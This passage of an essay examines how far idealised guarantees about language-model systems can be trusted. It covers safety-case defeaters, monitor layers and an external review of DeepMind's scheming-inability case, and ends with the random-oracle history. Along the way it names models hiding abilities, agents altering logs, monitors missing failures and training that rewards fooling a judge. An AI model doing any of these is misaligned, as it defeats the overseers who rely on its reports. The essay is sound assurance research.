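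The 15% in this example is an upper bound on the chance of failure, because a system can work even when an assumption is false. If a false assumption led to failure only one time in ten, the chance of failure would be 1.5%. But the reviewer would need separate evidence for that one-in-ten rate, because the theorem covers only the case where the assumptions hold.

The proof may also be wrong. One safety analysis of a particle accelerator put the risk of a disaster below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that a one in 10,000 chance of error per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw in the argument, over a million times the stated risk. Two researchers did find a gap in the argument, which they repaired, but by then the accelerator had been running for five years. Theorems about language models have had errors too, such as the false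 bound on long runs in the 4/δ paper and the mistaken theorem in the first preprint on prover-estimator debate. A proof assistant can remove most of the doubt about whether a proof is correct, but not the doubt about its assumptions.

The sum also combines a failure rate per run (one in a million) with a degree of belief about all the runs together (15%). Describing the system as "at most 15% likely to fail" hides this difference. If the assumptions hold, a company that runs the system 100,000 times has at most a 10% chance of seeing any failure. If they don't, every run depends on the same false assumption, and there could be thousands of failures.

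### When a second argument helps

If the three assumptions are independent, the result barely changes, to 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. If they were always true or false together, it would be 5%. A proof needs all of its assumptions to hold, so it is better for them to fail together than separately.

When either of two arguments would be enough, sharing an assumption makes it more likely that both fail. Suppose each argument rests on three assumptions, each 95% likely to hold. If all six are independent, each argument has a 14.3% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is about 2%. If the two arguments share one assumption, for instance that the model doesn't recognise tests, the chance that both fail is 5.9%, and strengthening the other assumptions can't bring it below 5%.

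Physicists layered arguments in this way to assess whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole. They argued that any black hole it made would quickly decay. They also argued that, if black holes didn't decay, cosmic rays would already have created some that destroyed stars astronomers can still see. The second argument matters only if the first is wrong, and it relies mostly on different evidence.

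In a system with a language model, the second layer is often a monitor. A monitor that catches 90% of failures in tests reduces the 15% to 1.5% only if it also catches 90% of the failures that occur when the assumptions are false. If the monitor uses the same model, it may miss those failures. A fallback with a no-harm guarantee is a better second layer because it doesn't depend on the model.

### Rate the assumption or restate the theorem?

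Putting a probability on an oracle assumption is a problem because most such assumptions are strictly false. No real model is exactly Bayesian or perfectly unbiased, so P(A) is 0 and the formula gives a limit of 100%. Ord and colleagues deal with this by asking whether a theory is adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose, as Newton's mechanics is for most engineering. But judging adequacy requires working out how the conclusion changes as the assumption becomes less accurate.

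That calculation is itself another way to discount. It replaces "if A holds, B holds" with "if A is off by at most ε, B is off by at most g(ε)", where g shows how fast the conclusion degrades. The rate varies greatly among the guarantees discussed so far:

| Ideal guarantee | Violation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A four-stage retry loop takes 8 attempts on average | The success rate is 0.4, not 0.5 | 10 attempts |
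| Advice that points uphill leads to the optimum | The advice has a constant bias | The loop stops short by a distance proportional to the bias |
| An agent's regret is at most 10√T | It also loses a constant c per step | The extra loss equals the main term after a million steps if c = 0.01, and after 100 million if c = 0.001 |
| A million votes in a row succeed with probability 99% | The model always fails on a share u of the steps | 98% if u is one in 100 million, 36% if u is one in a million |
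| A seller gets at least 50% of the highest price | The forecast is off by one cent | 2% |

A reviewer could accept a rough estimate of the success rate in the retry loop, but in the million-step task even a careful estimate from 10,000 steps would be far too imprecise.

A reviewer can restate the theorem to allow for a violated assumption if the size of the violation can be measured in the actual system and the result at that size is still useful. When the assumption is simply true or false, the reviewer has to estimate the probability that it holds instead. This applies to assumptions about whether a model is hiding an ability, whether an agent has altered its logs, and whether the test covered the kinds of input that occur in use.

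Many guarantees need both methods. Suppose a process has 100 steps and fails if any step is wrong. People check 3,000 randomly chosen steps and find no errors, so the error rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. At that rate the process fails at most 10% of the time, and adding 5% for the chance that the sample was misleading gives 15%. If they check 30,000 steps and find no errors, the rate is below 0.018% with 99.5% confidence, and the total falls to about 2.3%. A confidence level is not strictly a probability that the claim is true, but the difference matters little in a calculation this rough. If the reviewer also sees a 5% chance that the steps in use differ from those sampled, the total rises to 7.3%, and checking more steps of the same kind can't bring it below 5%.

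*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes a probability inside a claim from confidence in the claim. For example, a forecaster may predict a sunny day with 95% confidence because such forecasts have been right 95% of the time. A developer can make a strong claim with low confidence or a weaker claim with high confidence. The paper also cites advice from two safety researchers, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, that if the goal is to establish a probability, that probability should be part of the argument, where the developer has to justify it. This favours restating the theorem wherever possible.

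### How safety cases record doubt

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason to doubt part of a safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for it. For example, if a safety case claims that a judge errs on fewer than 1% of questions, a new sample with 3% errors would rebut the claim, while the discovery that the sample used to support it contained only easy questions would undercut it.

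*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) ties confidence to the number and severity of the defeaters that people have considered and dealt with. The team must refute each defeater, change the system or the argument, or assess the remaining risk and openly accept it. Until it does one of these, the challenged claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported. By this rule, the blank boxes in the debate safety case leave its conclusion unsupported, however good its proofs are.

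*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler method, which is to report how many of the known defeaters the team has resolved, for example 9 out of 10. But the score is the same whether the unresolved defeater is trivial or fatal, and a team can raise it by listing more defeaters that are easy to resolve.

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in a small part of a published safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days, and it depended on seven components. They used two formulas. The first adds up the doubts about the components, as in the basic discount, and the second multiplies the confidences. With illustrative confidences between 60% and 90%, the second formula gives 17% confidence in the claim. The first supports no confidence,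 because the doubts add up to more than 100%. For 95% confidence in the claim, each component would need about 99.3%, which they think would be extremely hard to reach.

Under these formulas, a developer who spells out a hidden assumption adds another component and so lowers the calculated confidence, even though the argument is now more transparent. Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual adjustments to correct for this, but that makes the result more subjective. Barrett and colleagues still found that trying to produce the numbers can improve a safety case.

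*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a later review that gave its assessment in words instead of numbers. The review took six people about four person-months. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Such harm, it said, would require a model to have both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its situation, and tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these.

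The reviewers found counterexamples to the claim about stealth. In 2024, for instance, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. They gave no point estimates because the pieces of evidence overlapped and any numbers would have been highly subjective.

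*Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that confidence figures can create "an illusion of rigor", and recommends recording the reasons for each doubt, the assumptions behind it and its severity. A safety case can also give a precise figure without justifying it. In a worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), one open defeater, or unresolved doubt, is that the main claim sets a target of 1 in 10,000 with no derivation or assessment of confidence.

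Rough numbers are still useful for rejecting a claim. If the claimed risk is below 1 in 10,000 but nobody would put the doubt about one crucial assumption below 1%, the argument doesn't support the claim, whether that doubt is 1% or 20%.

### Five questions for a reviewer

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and Hunter, 2025) sorts defeaters into seven broad categories because engineers had no structured way to search for them. For proofs that treat a language model as an oracle, a reviewer can find many of the common defeaters by asking five questions.

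1. Would a random generator satisfy the assumption? If so, the theorem can't show that the model helps, as with the convergence proof for wireless network settings. This is not a fault in a guarantee that is meant to cover any model.

2. Does the assumption already contain the conclusion? If a judge gives "unerring" signals about when to stop, it follows almost at once that the system stops at the right time. A reviewer can ask whether someone who accepted the assumption would have accepted the conclusion without the proof. Evidence can be circular too. Barrett and colleagues' checklist of defeaters gives the example of a test that is meant to show that AI systems lack an ability, but whose design assumes that they lack it.

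3. Did anyone measure it in the same system? The measurements for CAPO came from a specially trained rewriter, while the basic version uses an off-the-shelf one. In the DeepMind case, the external reviewers could not tell whether "the AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools and long-term memory, which might give it further abilities.

4. What happens if it is slightly false? Some guarantees degrade slowly and others collapse, as the harm guardrail did. If a paper has no error term, the reviewer can ask for one or run a simulation in which, say, the model always fails on 1% of the inputs.

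5. Does the abstract state it? People who decide whether to use a system may read nothing else. A limitation that appears only in the body of a paper can disappear when others cite the result.

Cryptographers have had more than thirty years of experience with the last problem.

### The random oracle, from 1986 to 2026

In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to turn a conversation into a proof that anyone can check later. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) explains it with a student who has solved 100 problems. The student seals each answer in a box, and a professor opens ten boxes at random. Because the student couldn't know which ten would be opened, correct answers in those boxes are evidence that most of the others are correct. Fiat and Shamir replaced the professor with a hash function, which scrambles data into a short, random-looking output.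 The student feeds the sealed answers into the function, and the output determines which boxes to open.

In *Random Oracles are Practical*, Bellare and Rogaway (1993) turned proofs that assume a truly random function into a general design method, but warned that such proofs don't guarantee security once a real hash function replaces the random one. Canetti and colleagues report that many people nevertheless came to believe that any successful attack would have to exploit a flaw in the particular hash function. In 1996, David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved the Fiat–Shamir method secure, assuming a truly random function.

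In 1998, Canetti and colleagues refuted that belief with schemes that fail with every real hash function. They also showed how to alter practically any secure scheme so that it stays secure in the ideal world but has no secure version in the real one. In the early 2000s, researchers constructed protocols that fail specifically under the Fiat–Shamir method. All these examples were artificial, and engineers kept using the method.

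Experience seemed to justify relying on proofs that assume a random oracle. In *The random oracle model*, Koblitz and Menezes (2015) argued that there was no evidence that needing this assumption in a security proof indicates a practical weakness in the protocol. They also gave examples of protocols that had been redesigned to avoid the assumption and had gained weaknesses that the originals didn't have.

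In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov published an attack on a proof system in commercial use. Such systems let someone prove that a program produced a certain output, and blockchains use them to check work done by outside computers. The system hashes the program, then uses further hashes to choose which steps of the computation to inspect. The researchers wrote a program that takes its own hash as an input, computes which steps the system will inspect, and makes those steps look correct, so the system accepts a false output. The attack works with any hash function, and the malicious code can be part of a program that otherwise works properly.

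The old security proof is correct, but it assumes that the hash function is truly random and so has no short code. A real hash function does have short code, which the attack includes in a program to predict the inspections.

The company that makes the system soon released a patch that requires the program being checked to be simpler than the hash function, which Quanta Magazine notes may not suit every application. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) has since extended the attack to systems where a program generates the statement to be proved, including variants of the published systems Spartan and Aurora. Fenzi also proves that a fairly simple change, computing the first hash from the generated statement instead of the program, restores the security of the underlying protocol.

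Experts disagree about how dangerous the attack is. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, expects no practical attacks to result and calls the vulnerable situations "still highly contrived". Canetti thinks it is "probably a pretty serious attack", because someone could slip the malicious code into a complex program unnoticed.

### Where the comparison fails

The history of hash functions doesn't show that an idealised proof about a language model is safe to rely on for decades. Language models violate their oracle assumptions on ordinary inputs, as the tests of voting and Bayesian updating showed, whereas a good hash function behaves like a random one on such inputs, and it took an elaborate attack to expose the difference. Cryptographers can also study one published hash function for many years, while a model may change within months.

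In another respect, the comparison is too pessimistic about language models. People can often measure a model's error rate or bias, whereas the gap between a hash function and a random function has no obvious size, so a cryptographer can't easily add an error term for it to the proof.

The closest parallel is a system where a person or process can choose the model's inputs using knowledge of how it behaves. An outsider might write part of the prompt, or a training process might reward whatever fools the judge. A low error rate on ordinary inputs then gives little protection, just as a hash function's random-looking output did not prevent the 2025 attack.

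### What idealised theorems are good for

Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi disagreed about what their 1998 result implied and wrote separate conclusions. Canetti called the random oracle a bad abstraction because security in the ideal world predicts so little about security in the real one. Goldreich thought it could serve as a sanity check that rules out some bad designs without showing that the rest are good. Halevi considered it a very useful engineering tool. He preferred standards based on schemes with security proofs in the random oracle model to standards based on schemes without them, since the proofs at least rule out a broad class of attacks.

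For language models, Goldreich's view seems the most useful. For example, a theorem by He and colleagues gives designers a reason not to rely on imitation without exploration, even with a perfectly trained model. An imperfect model might do better, since its random mistakes could lead it to explore, but nobody would want to rely on that.

Idealised theorems can also reveal trade-offs that are hard to find by experiment, such as how steeply the compute needed for voting rises with the number of steps in each call. When a theorem's assumption is precise, reviewers can also tell what evidence to collect. Before anyone had proved a regret bound for agents like RAFA, nobody had a particular reason to measure how far a model's predictions are from the exact posterior during the agent's own runs. A safety case can now list that unknown distance as a defeater until someone measures it.

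Halevi's preference is reasonable when two designs are otherwise equally good. Choosing a worse system to get a better theorem would be a mistake, one that some of the cryptographers in Koblitz and Menezes's examples made when they tried to avoid random oracles. A reviewer who accepted only proofs without oracle assumptions could cause a similar problem, because designers can most easily satisfy that demand by giving the model almost nothing to do.
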